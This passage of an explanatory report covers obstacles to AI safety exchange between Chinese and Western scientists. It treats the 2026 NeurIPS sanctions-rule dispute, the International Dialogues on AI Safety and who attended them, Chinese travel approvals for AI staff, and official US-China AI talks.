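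In March 2026 NeurIPS caused a separate dispute when its handbook appeared to bar papers from any institution on a broad American sanctions database. The database included dozens of Chinese entities, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The organisers reversed the rule four days later, apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. But the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential state-backed body, had already withdrawn travel funding. Even after the reversal, it refused to count papers at the 2026 conference as achievements when judging scientists' work. A former NeurIPS organiser in China told The Wire China that many of his colleagues had decided not to submit papers, for fear of hurting their careers.

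These conferences cover all of machine learning, so nobody can say how much safety work the disputes and visa problems have prevented.

### Can Chinese scientists attend safety dialogues?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West to agree on joint statements. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Organisers have held five dialogues since 2023, none of them in the United States, so participants have not needed American visas to attend.

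| Meeting | Date | Chinese participation |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue near Oxford | October 2023 | Andrew Yao signed the statement |
| Dialogue in Beijing | March 2024 | Yao signed the statement |
| Dialogue in Venice | 2024 | Yao signed the statement |
| Dialogue in Shanghai | July 2025 | Yao attended |
| Dialogue in London | 2026 | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin attended |
| US Senate event in Washington | April 2026 | Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke, in person or by video |

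Yao, a dean at Tsinghua, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The signatures come from *International Dialogues on AI Safety* and do not prove that he travelled to Oxford or Venice. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) provides better evidence of his trip to London. The participants warned that criminals and other groups with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year.

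Tsinghua University published that account about a week after Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private Chinese firms needed approval to go abroad. Yao and Zhang now hold university posts, so their attendance shows only that some eminent academics could still travel. An engineer at DeepSeek may know more than they do about how a leading Chinese model behaves, but there is no public list of company staff who were refused permission to attend a safety meeting. Organisers might also stop inviting people who seem unlikely to get permission, and those absences would not be recorded as refusals.

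Foreigners can also go to China. In March 2026 the head of the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, led a delegation to Tsinghua, and the forum's researchers met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai. Such visits avoid both American entry restrictions and Chinese exit controls. But some Americans are reluctant to go. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

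Contact between scientists may not change what governments do. China Focus argues that the Americans who attend these dialogues rarely work with the people who advise Congress on AI strategy. Chinese institutions are closer to their government, which gives their scientists more influence at home but makes it harder for foreigners to tell whether those scientists speak for themselves. The two governments have since restarted an official dialogue on AI. Tsinghua CISS thinks the remaining obstacles are more political than technical, and urges both sides not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet.
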